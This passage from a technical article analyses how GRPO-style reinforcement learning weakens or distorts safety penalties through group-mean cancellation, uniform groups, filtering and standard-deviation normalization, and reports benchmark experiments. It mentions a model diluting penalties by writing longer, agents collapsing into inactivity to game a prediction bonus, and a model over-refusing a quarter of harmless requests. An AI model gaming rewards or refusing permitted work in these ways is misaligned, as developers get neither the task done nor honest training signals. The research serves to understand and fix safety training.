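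Comparing several groups with one another can also keep a shared penalty from canceling out. *s³* (2026) trains teams of agents by running eight independent teams on each problem and giving every member its team's reward minus the average over teams. Members of a team still share a reward, but rewards differ between teams, so subtracting the average doesn't remove the penalty. However, each response is also penalized for what its teammates did. Arabi and colleagues tried a similar approach, splitting 256 responses into four subgroups of 64. On their main training targets, the median error after training was the same as the untrained model's, although the model improved on some types of distribution.

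Overlapping subsets make better use of the same samples. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores many subsets of the sampled responses and credits each response with the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. In the leak example, the four responses form six pairs, three of which contain the leak. If every pair with a leak scores −1, the leaking response gets an advantage of −0.5 and each clean one gets +1/6. Because the method needs more samples than each scored set contains, the objective is now the chance of a leak in two responses rather than four.

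Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) study a closely related objective, the expected best reward among $K$ samples, in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. Replacing the highest reward with the highest cost turns this objective into a penalty on the worst response. They found that even a leave-one-out average can be a faulty baseline here, because the other responses' scores come from comparisons that include the response left out. They fix this by leaving that response out of the comparisons too. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this lowered gradient variance by an average of 77% compared with an existing method without such a baseline.

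### Experiments with diversity and opinion rewards

Gao and colleagues first tested their predictions where they could read the model's probabilities directly. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, to answer prompts with one of four letters worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response also earned $\lambda$ times the share of its groupmates that chose a different letter. After 500 steps, the probabilities of the four letters were:

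| Method | G | λ | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 0, 1 or 5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 1 | 0.88, 0.12, 0, 0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 3 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Baseline independent of the group | 2 | 1 | 0.76, 0.24, 0, 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 1 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.14, 0.04 |

With groups of two, a bonus of weight 5 gave the same result as no bonus. With groups of four, tripling the coefficient brought GRPO to almost the same probabilities as Team-GRPO, as the formula predicts. In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact endpoint, the total absolute error across the four letters was at most 0.018.

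The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its answers would vary as much as people's do. The reward rose with the real popularity of the chosen answer and fell when other responses in the group gave the same answer. With two responses per question, the penalty for matching answers cancels, and only the reward for popularity remains.

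After 200 steps with groups of two, GRPO had raised the squared error on unseen questions from 0.20 to 0.49. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's answers were identical. Team-GRPO lowered the error to 0.08 with the same number of samples, and a baseline independent of the group lowered it to 0.13. With groups of four and eight, GRPO's error fell only to 0.18.

For open-ended writing, Gao and colleagues used a DARLING-style reward with $\lambda = 2$ and tested on 400 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts how many of ten answers to a prompt are distinct. The untrained model averaged 4.33 distinct answers. Training with groups of two lowered this to 2.65 with GRPO and raised it to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. The quality of the first answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04 with GRPO and to 8.51 with Team-GRPO, so a developer who looked at one answer at a time would have preferred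 the GRPO model despite its loss of diversity. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 2 made GRPO's training responses more alike.

Other researchers, however, have reported diversity gains from ordinary GRPO with group-dependent rewards. After training with GAPO, a 32-billion-parameter model named an average of 147 different items in 500 attempts at requests such as "name a city", up from 24. GAPO used groups of 32, in which a pairwise penalty keeps 48% of its weight, and all valid items were equally good, so no task reward competed with the diversity reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that DARLING, using groups of eight, achieved higher quality and diversity than plain GRPO. In exact calculations by Gao and colleagues for a reward of this type, GRPO reached 96% of Team-GRPO's objective with groups of eight, but 83% with groups of two. The damage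 depends heavily on group size and on how strongly the other rewards compete with the group term.

None of these experiments penalized a model for leaks or other unsafe behaviour. The conclusions about safety penalties follow from the algebra, which depends on how a reward varies across the group and not on what it measures. The experiments also don't show whether Team-GRPO would make a large model noticeably safer.

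### What the correction costs

Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls for pairwise penalties, since the trainer can delete one response from the table of similarities it already has. The leak charge also needs no extra calls if a classifier has flagged each response separately. If a judge model has to read the whole group to set the charge, the trainer must call it again with each response left out, so a group of eight takes nine calls instead of one.

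The updates are also noisier. For a diversity bonus, Gao and colleagues calculated a variance 1.1 to 2.1 times that of the leave-one-out baseline in groups of four or more, after adjusting for step size, and about five times in groups of three. Sampling more prompts per update reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias.

Developers also need to pass the result to the trainer as an advantage. If they pass it as a reward, the code subtracts another group mean. Arabi and colleagues subtracted the mean from their own corrected signal and proved that this adds a bias of order $1/G$ toward repeating the same answers. The bias was small in their groups of 64. In groups of two, it is as bad as the original problem, because the second subtraction turns the corrected signal back into GRPO's advantages.

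## Groups in which every response is safe or every response is unsafe

Penalizing each response for its own violations avoids the cancellations described so far, unless all the responses in a group break the rule or none do. In those groups, the penalty cancels just as a constant one does. Most groups are like this when violations are very rare or nearly universal.

### The chance of a mixed group

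Let $p$ be the probability that a response to a particular prompt breaks the rule, and suppose the model samples the $G$ responses independently. All of them violate with probability $p^G$ and none with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance that a group contains both kinds is

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Violation rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
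| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged, so a model that complies with a harmful request 99% of the time produces mixed groups as rarely as one that complies 1% of the time.

Most measurements of uniform groups come from mathematics, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 problems and finds that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform, as would 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 11.2% of the problems in either all or none of 64 attempts. If its true success rates on those problems are exactly 100% or 0%, groups of any size would be uniform. In a GRPO run with groups of eight,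 reported in *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the share of uniform groups rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. The share peaked at 85% in a run reported in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026).

### Sparse, but not biased

A penalty that vanishes from 92% of groups might seem to be 92% too weak. With mean-centring alone, it isn't. In the earlier two-outcome example, if $k$ of the $G$ responses violate, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ pushes the violation logit by

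$$-\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}, \qquad \text{which averages} \qquad -\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$$

The true gradient is $-p(1-p)$. Using a group mean instead of a leave-one-out baseline shrinks the average gradient estimate only by a constant factor, which is 7/8 in groups of eight, whether violations are rare or common. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that the expected sum of squared advantages in a group is $(G-1)p(1-p)$, which stays above zero even when nearly every group is uniform.

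Rarer violations make the penalty gradient noisier relative to its average size. At a 1% violation rate, 92.3% of groups of eight give no penalty gradient, and the rest give one about 13 times the average across all groups. The trainer has to average about 12 groups before the noise falls to the size of the average gradient. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each contains no violations 60% of the time. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it multiplies the gradient and its noise equally.

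The constant factor of 7/8 holds only without division by the group's standard deviation, which rescales each group by a different amount.

### When every response is unsafe

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* that GRPO assigns zero advantage to every response in a group, whether all the responses are safe or all are unsafe. The missing penalty matters little on a prompt that the model already handles safely, but it is more serious when every response is harmful. GRPO is only partly responsible, since the true gradient $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of an unsafe response, is also tiny when $p$ is close to 1. A method that uses only the model's own samples has little to learn from until one of them is safe.

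If the task reward is also uniform, only terms outside the advantage can still act on that prompt. Trainers often include a KL penalty, with coefficient $\lambda_{KL}$, and sometimes an entropy bonus, with coefficient $\lambda_H$, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more responses. Chen and colleagues derive where these two terms lead if every response within reach is unsafe:

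$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL} + \lambda_H}$$

With equal coefficients, as in their experiments, $\alpha$ is one half. Two harmful answers that start with probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at 67% and 33%, so the model gives more varied harmful answers but is no safer.

The theorem assumes that no safe response is reachable, so it doesn't prove that an entropy bonus can never lead to one. If one harmful answer had a probability of 99.99% and one refusal had 0.01%, the same flattening would raise the refusal to about 1%. A real model spreads probability over far more harmful answers, so the refusal could gain less or nothing. The derivation also omits the other prompts in the batch, which change the same weights and may change the response to this prompt. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, those prompts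 are the only remaining influence on that response.

### Task rewards can hide a uniform group

Developers usually detect groups that produce no gradient by checking whether the total reward varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the first step. This check works when there is a single reward, but a safety penalty is usually combined with a task reward. In the earlier example with task rewards of $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and costs of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, the total reward varies, so the group passes the check even though the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient.

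Most groups in a run can be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Suppose the model solves a task half the time and independently breaks a safety rule 1% of the time. In groups of eight, the total reward varies in 99% of groups, but only 7.8% of those contain both safe and unsafe responses. A log that tracks only variation in total reward would show almost no wasted groups, even though the safety penalty had no effect in about nine out of ten.

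Filters can make the same mistake. The best-known is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It discards every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, then keeps sampling until the batch is full. The test looks at accuracy alone, although DAPO also adds a length penalty to the reward. In the version documented in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to an open-source training library, the developer chooses the metric, and the example configuration uses accuracy. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps groups with nonzero standard deviation. With $\lambda = 0.5$, filters on accuracy and on total reward treat three groups as follows:

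| Task rewards | Costs | Penalty changes advantages? | Accuracy filter | Total-reward filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | No | Keeps | Keeps |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Drops | Keeps |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | No | Drops | Drops |

The accuracy filter is a problem in the middle row, where all four responses solve the task and one breaks the rule. Safety is the only thing left to learn from this group, but the filter discards it. This will happen more often as the model gets better at the task.

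Filtering on the safety cost itself would fix this, but it would require more sampling. verl's example draws up to ten batches of 1,536 prompts to find 512 usable ones. With groups of 16 and a violation rate of 0.1%, ten batches would yield only about 244 groups with both safe and unsafe responses, and the trainer would stop with an error. Some versions, including the one in Ellison and colleagues' experiments, redraw responses to the same prompt until the group contains both kinds. Redrawing also changes the penalty's effective weight. In groups of eight, it multiplies the average push per retained group by 13 at a 1% violation rate and leaves it almost unchanged at 50%.

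The benefit of dynamic sampling for the task reward is uncertain. Adding it to the other DAPO changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, but in verl's reproduction, the model scored 50% without it and 52% with it.

### GRPO on harmful prompts

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with GRPO on harmful prompts, using a reward that depended only on whether the response was safe. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe. If the violation rate were the same for all prompts, it would have to be 92% to produce this result, well above the rates these models showed on standard benchmarks. The models probably complied with some requests nearly every time and refused others. On the difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high during training while those responses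 became more varied in meaning, as the theorem predicts.

For the main comparison, they trained four models for 4,500 steps on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, and XSTest measures how often it refuses a harmless request. Lower is better on all four. Each cell gives the percentage before and after ordinary GRPO:

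| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2 → 32.6 | 8.3 → 32.0 | 43.0 → 34.5 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 22.6 → 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 → 27.7 | 4.5 → 2.2 | 38.4 → 30.1 | 0.4 → 2.0 | 19.6 → 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0 → 31.9 | 63.6 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 36.5 | 1.2 → 6.4 | 43.7 → 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3 → 18.8 | 54.0 → 7.7 | 49.7 → 12.4 | 0.4 → 25.6 | 39.1 → 16.1 |

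GRPO lowered the rate of harmful answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so uniform groups slow safety training but don't stop it. The exception is Qwen3-4B on StrongREJECT, where the rate almost quadrupled. Zero advantages could explain why the rate didn't fall, but not why it rose so much. The DeepSeek 8B model was safer partly because it refused requests too readily, including a quarter of the harmless ones.

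Their own method, Beacon, has four parts:

- It ranks the responses in each group by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest and so on inward, and drops the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps.
- For every harmful prompt, it adds a supervised loss that makes a prepared safe response more likely.
- It scores responses to harmful prompts on safety alone, but takes usefulness and honesty into account on harmless ones.
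- It adds an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only.

Beacon reduced the average error to 1.7% and 1.9% on the two Qwen models, 16.3% on DeepSeek 7B and 6.3% on DeepSeek 8B. On Qwen3-8B, three existing methods that address vanishing advantages, NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO, had errors between 16.1% and 16.5%, slightly worse than GRPO's 15.5%.

It is less clear that Beacon works by repairing uniform groups. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO with only the filtering step reached an error of 5.2%, yet dropping two of eight responses can't create a signal when all eight get the same reward. Removing the safe responses from the full method raised the error only to 4.7%. Without the two parts that protect harmless requests, refusals on XSTest rose to 14.4%. The 2.4% average error reported for that version can't be the same four-benchmark average, because XSTest alone would add 3.6 points.

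### Remedies that need an occasional safe response

Larger groups help less than the table of mixed groups suggests. Suppose a developer can sample only 64 responses to prompts with a 1% violation rate. One group of 64 has a 47% chance of being mixed, and eight groups of eight have the same chance of including at least one mixed group, because both depend on whether any of the 64 responses violates. With mean-centring, the ratio of noise to average push is also nearly the same. Larger groups matter more when the trainer divides by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO's average update on a prompt with a 5% success rate is 54% of its large-group value in groups of eight, and reaches 95% only in groups of 69.

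A trainer can also make the responses in a group less alike. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) samples responses jointly so that they cover more of the model's distribution, and finds fewer uniform groups at the same group size. This works only if the distribution includes some safe responses.

Ellison and colleagues instead choose prompts in advance. They train briefly on 512 prompts, measure how the success rate changes across the whole pool, and favour prompts that the model no longer fails every time but that have not become too easy. On mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of mixed groups from 46% to 61% and required extra samples equal to 15% of those in the main run. Applied to safety, the method would use fewer samples on prompts that keep producing only unsafe responses, which may be the ones the developer worries about most.

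Rewarding a rare success can also harm the model. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), some runs that trained on a single hard mathematics problem made the model worse, because the rare rewarded answers came from guesses or faulty reasoning. Similarly, if a safety classifier passes a garbled answer as harmless, GRPO could reinforce the garbling.

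### Remedies for uniformly unsafe groups

A graded cost can separate answers that a binary cost would score the same. If a classifier rates the harm of four unsafe answers as 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, training favours the answer rated 0.6. This assumes that the differences in score reflect real differences in harm. It also gives a positive advantage to an answer that is still unsafe.

Historical baselines compare a group with earlier ones, so all-safe and all-unsafe groups can produce different updates. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts prompts into clusters by meaning and keeps a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. Its baseline is a weighted average of the cluster's mean and the group's own, and it blends the variances in the same way. Suppose 60% of earlier responses in a cluster were unsafe, each received a penalty of 1, and the cluster and group statistics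 get equal weight. An all-unsafe group then has a baseline of −0.8 and advantages of −0.58, while an all-safe group has advantages of +0.87.

The method assumes that prompts in a cluster are comparable and that some of them have had safe responses. If every response in the cluster's history was unsafe, the baseline approaches −1 and the training signal again shrinks toward zero. Chang and colleagues report an average of 51.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for GRPO, but they did not test the method on safety.

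Other methods construct an advantage directly. One variant in *CAST* (2026) assigns fixed advantages to all-correct and all-wrong groups. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding imaginary failures to an all-correct group. The safety counterpart would add an imaginary safe response to an all-unsafe group. With eight real responses, each would get an advantage of −0.35. Adding more imaginary responses makes the advantages larger, but according to the paper, larger advantages don't mean better results. Yu and colleagues compare each token's probability with its probability under the reference policy. In an all-wrong group, they most strongly penalize the tokens that the model has become more confident about, because they assume that those tokens are to blame.

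All of these push the model away from what it sampled without showing it a safe alternative. If nearly all its other likely responses are also harmful, most of the probability taken from the sampled responses goes to them. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a similar barrier with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that never solved a path-finding puzzle. Rewards for partial progress, finer credit for individual steps and incentives for diversity all failed. Mixing in easier puzzles worked, but only if they required the same kind of search. The equivalent for safety would be to add milder harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses, in the hope that it learns to refuse the original ones too.

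Safe reference responses, as in Beacon, supply the missing gradient through a separate loss that has no baseline. Beacon takes its references from *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tells the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then keeps the answers that a safety classifier accepts. This assumes that the model can still recognize harm when told to look for it, which may not be true of a model without earlier safety training. Fine-tuning on these responses alone, with no reinforcement learning, cut Qwen3-8B's average error from 19.6% to 4.5%.

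The instruction to refuse matters because ordinary sampling has the same problem as GRPO. When Lee and colleagues left it out and kept only prompts for which all five sampled responses were safe, the average error was 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. If the model answers a prompt safely 10% of the time, all five responses will be safe only once in 100,000 tries, so the training data consisted almost entirely of prompts that needed no correction.

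## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes a penalty's weight by a different amount on each prompt because the standard deviation depends on the task reward as well as the penalty.

### The effective weight

Write $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_r$ for the standard deviations, within one group, of the task reward, the cost and the total reward $r = R - \lambda C$. The advantage then splits into a task part and a penalty part:

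$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_r} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_r}$$

To compare the penalty's strength across groups, measure the cost in its own standard deviations. The penalty part becomes

$$-w\,\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_C}, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_r}$$

The effective weight $w$ is the amount by which one standard deviation of extra cost lowers the advantage. The divisor itself contains $\lambda$:

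$$\sigma_r^2 = \sigma_R^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_C^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, C)$$

*CorrGRPO* (2026) gives the same identity for any number of reward terms and shows that it holds exactly in every sampled group.

In the running example, the first of four responses breaks the rule and $\lambda = 0.5$. Changing only the task rewards gives three very different results:

| Task rewards | Standard deviation of total reward | Effective weight | Penalty's contribution to the violator | Violator's advantage |
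|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 4.88 | 0.044 | −0.08 | +0.95 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.22 | 1 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

With mean-centring alone, the penalty would contribute −0.375 in every row. The second row could arise in a run where some prompts give up to ten points, one per software test passed, and others give a single point for a correct answer. The same violation would then lower the advantage less than a tenth as much on the coding prompts as on the others. In the third row, all four responses do the task equally well, so only the penalty varies. The standard deviation of the total reward is therefore $\lambda\sigma_C$, and dividing by it cancels $\lambda$. The violating response gets −1.73 whether $\lambda$ is 0.001 or 50, which is the lowest advantage possible in a group of four.

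The same coefficient therefore has different effects on different prompts, and on some prompts it has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the balance between task and safety within a group, because both parts have the same divisor. The violator in the first row still needs a $\lambda$ above two thirds before its advantage turns negative. The division does change how much each group counts relative to the others. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, because the divisor is shared, adjusting one penalty weight also alters the contribution of every other term.

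The effective weight also depends on the covariance between the task reward and the penalty. If the third response, which fails the task, breaks the rule instead of the first, the standard deviation of the total rises to 0.65 and the effective weight falls from 0.52 to 0.33. In this group, the division penalizes a violation less when it accompanies failure, though nobody chose that effect.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) measures a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For uncorrelated terms, this equals the effective weight. In the first row of the table, however, the correlation between the penalty term and the advantage is −0.17, because the one response that incurs the penalty also solves the task and gets an above-average total reward. The effective weight measures the strength of the penalty's contribution to the advantage, which the task reward can still outweigh.

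A term with a large weight can also have little influence if it hardly varies. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes this in a model that transcribes documents. The reward for correct content barely varied within groups, so it rarely determined which response ranked highest.

### When changing the coefficient does little

Raising $\lambda$ has diminishing returns even when task rewards differ. In the first row of the table, the violator's advantage falls from +0.30 at $\lambda = 0.5$ to −0.58 at 1 and −1.41 at 2. Increasing $\lambda$ fivefold, from 2 to 10, lowers it only to −1.72.

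Gao and colleagues note that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the ranking of the rewards. Suppose one response solves the task but breaks the rule, and the other fails the task without breaking the rule. With a penalty of $\lambda$, their rewards are $1-\lambda$ and 0. At any $\lambda$ below 1, the advantages are +1 and −1, so $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ give the same update. Just above 1, the signs flip, and training discourages the violation with advantages of the same size.

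Division also removes information about severity. Suppose all responses in two groups of four do their tasks equally well, but one response in each group is penalized. In the first group, that response explains how to make a poison and gets a penalty of 9. In the second, it is slightly rude and gets a penalty of 0.1. Both responses end up with the same normalized advantage, −1.73.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn noise in a safety classifier into a strong signal. If the task rewards tie, the earlier costs of 0.81, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80 give advantages of −1.41, +1.41, 0 and 0. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes the same effect for rewards that are continuous, noisy and close together. In open-ended writing with a learned reward model, removing the division improved quality and diversity. Removing it made little difference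 when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

Most trainers add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Lowering the coefficient $\lambda$ does weaken the penalty once $\lambda\sigma_C$ is as small as that constant, but the constant may be as small as one millionth.

### The "dark room" experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang's study of a small prediction bonus, is named after an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises doesn't go to a dark room where nothing happens.

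Wang trained Qwen3 agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks of up to 50 steps each. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and earned $\lambda$ times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These rewards add up to at most $\lambda$ over an episode. This resembles potential-based shaping, but Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't apply because the potential depends on the model's own predictions.

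When all four attempts in a group fail, they have the same task reward. Write $s_i$ for the total change in attempt $i$'s prediction score. If the prediction bonus accounts for nearly all the remaining variation, then

$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

This is the tied row of the earlier table again. Wang predicted in advance that changing $\lambda$ would make no difference, and trained the 4-billion-parameter model with three values:

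| λ | Size of advantages in all-fail groups | Success at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | up to 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | up to 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | up to 7.2 | 1.0% |
| No prediction bonus | | 49.5% |

Advantages this large were possible because the trainer treated each step as a separate sample and computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200 of them. The largest possible advantage with 200 values is about 14, compared with about 1.7 if the trainer had normalized four totals, one per attempt. If one step out of 200 earns 0.1 and the others earn nothing, that step gets an advantage of about 14, and it would get the same if it earned 0.001. The limit on the episode total offered no protection because the trainer never normalized that total.

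The failure reinforced itself because training favoured agents whose surroundings were easy to predict, and those agents completed fewer tasks, which produced more all-fail groups. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one. Only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so a developer who monitored only compliance with the rules would have preferred the collapsed agent.

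To find the cause, Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation and kept the mean subtraction. Success at the end of training was then 51.6% with the prediction bonus and 52.6% without it, so the bonus did no harm but brought no benefit. Keeping the division and discarding all-fail groups also prevented collapse, though success reached only 39.6%. When Wang removed the division only after the agent had collapsed, success stayed at zero for the next 50 training steps.

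Most of these conditions had only one training run, and all of them used Qwen3 models. However, the collapse recurred at three model sizes, at three group sizes and on a second benchmark, WebShop.

How far the result applies to safety penalties depends on how the agent's behavior can change the penalty. When Wang replaced the prediction bonus with random rewards of similar variance, success fell to 23.4% but never stayed at zero, so the permanent collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can learn to earn. An agent can often avoid a safety penalty by doing nothing. In a group where every attempt fails, one that stalls harmlessly would get a higher advantage than one that breaks a rule while trying to finish. But a penalty for violations stops varying once no attempt breaks a rule, whereas the prediction bonus kept varying until the agent had collapsed. A safety penalty might therefore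 push an agent into inactivity and then stop contributing to the gradient.

### The case for dividing

There is a good argument for dividing by the standard deviation when correctness is the only reward. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat the division as an adaptive step size. An optimizer can safely take larger steps where the objective's gradient changes more slowly as the weights move. In a simplified model with one correct answer per question, they prove that the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$ for a success rate of $p$, limits how quickly the gradient can change. A question that the model answers correctly 99% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a question it answers correctly 50% of the time. Relative to the gradient, division therefore makes the step on the first question five times as large as the step on the second.

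Their proof gives GRPO a better convergence guarantee than the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. It assumes that the gradients of different questions don't interfere, which was roughly true at the start of training but less so later.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the standard deviation raised final accuracy from 95.1% to 97.2% on easier grade-school problems, from 84.2% to 87.1% on harder ones, and from 54.1% to 58.3% on a set of competition problems. On a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems, accuracy was about the same with division (85.9%) and without it (86.1%).

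This argument doesn't extend easily to a reward that includes a small penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, the divisor lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so division changes the relative weight of two questions by a factor of 1.5 at most. With an added penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, if all eight responses solve the task and one breaks the rule, the divisor is 0.0033, a hundred times smaller than the smallest value without the penalty. A small coefficient flattens the objective just as an easy question does, and the adaptive step compensates for both. This may speed up learning on an easy question, but it also undoes a developer's deliberate choice to keep the penalty small.

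### The case against dividing

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the division even when the reward measures only correctness. Rewards on very easy and very hard questions have low standard deviations, so the division gives those questions more weight than questions of medium difficulty. They call this a question-level difficulty bias.

Bay and Yearick show that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each question's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. This changes the objective from the average of $p$ to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. On their large set of mathematics problems, the share of the total gradient from very easy and very hard problems rises from 13.9% to 24.7%.

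If safety is the only reward, this bias is mild and perhaps useful. In groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation makes the average push against violations about three times as strong at a violation rate of 1%, and about twice as strong at 50%. The distortion becomes severe only when the reward combines a small term with a large one that sometimes has the same value for every response in the group.

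Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation and also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. Under the original formula, a violating response of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight per token that a 100-token violation gets, so the model can dilute a penalty by writing more. Dr. GRPO kept reasoning accuracy while preventing wrong answers from growing steadily longer. Because it removes both divisions, these results don't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

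Two other experiments isolate the effect of the division, and in both it changed where training ended up, not just how fast it got there. In Gao and colleagues' four-letter experiment, with groups of four and a diversity bonus of weight 1, dividing lowered the final probability of the best letter from 0.88 to about 0.70. With groups of eight, dividing lowered it from 0.79 to 0.72.

The second experiment comes from *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events using scoring rules that give the highest average reward for honest probabilities. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Under the Brier score, which penalizes squared error, raising a forecast increases the reward at a rate of 0.4 if the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 1.6 if it doesn't. These effects cancel on average, since $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.2 \times 1.6$.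 Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the more common outcome has more total influence and the forecasts drift toward 100%. In the experiments, models trained with division did become overconfident. Removing it improved their probability scores without a significant change in accuracy.

A safety penalty that relies on rare but large deductions has the same weakness. If a shortcut gains a little reward on most prompts and does great harm on a few, division can shrink the penalty for that harm to the size of the small gains.

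### Keeping the division but limiting it

Developers can use the `scale_rewards` setting in Hugging Face's trainer to turn off the division or to divide by the whole batch's standard deviation instead. They can also keep the group's standard deviation but prevent it from becoming too small.

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) trains a phone assistant that earns extra reward for efficiency. When nearly every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ almost only in efficiency, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the efficiency coefficient. The trainer therefore sets a minimum for the divisor in those groups, equal to the standard deviation of success at a chosen success rate.

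If that rate were 75%, the minimum would be 0.43. In the running example's tied group, the violator's advantage would then be −0.87 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and −0.087 at $\lambda = 0.05$, instead of −1.73 in both cases. The advantage would scale with $\lambda$ up to $\lambda = 1$, where the group's actual standard deviation reaches the minimum. Above that, the actual standard deviation would be the divisor again.

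*REI* (2026) multiplies the penalty by the standard deviation of the group's original rewards before subtracting it. This makes the penalty equally strong whether the reward for success is 1 or 10. For a safety term, however, it would create the opposite problem in tied groups. Their original rewards have a standard deviation of zero, so the penalty would vanish where it is the only source of reward differences.

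### Overall scale and relative weight

Removing the division doesn't make the absolute size of rewards matter much, because the optimizer does some rescaling of its own. Most language-model training uses AdamW, which keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $\hat{v}$ of its square. Apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights, each update is proportional to

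$$\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

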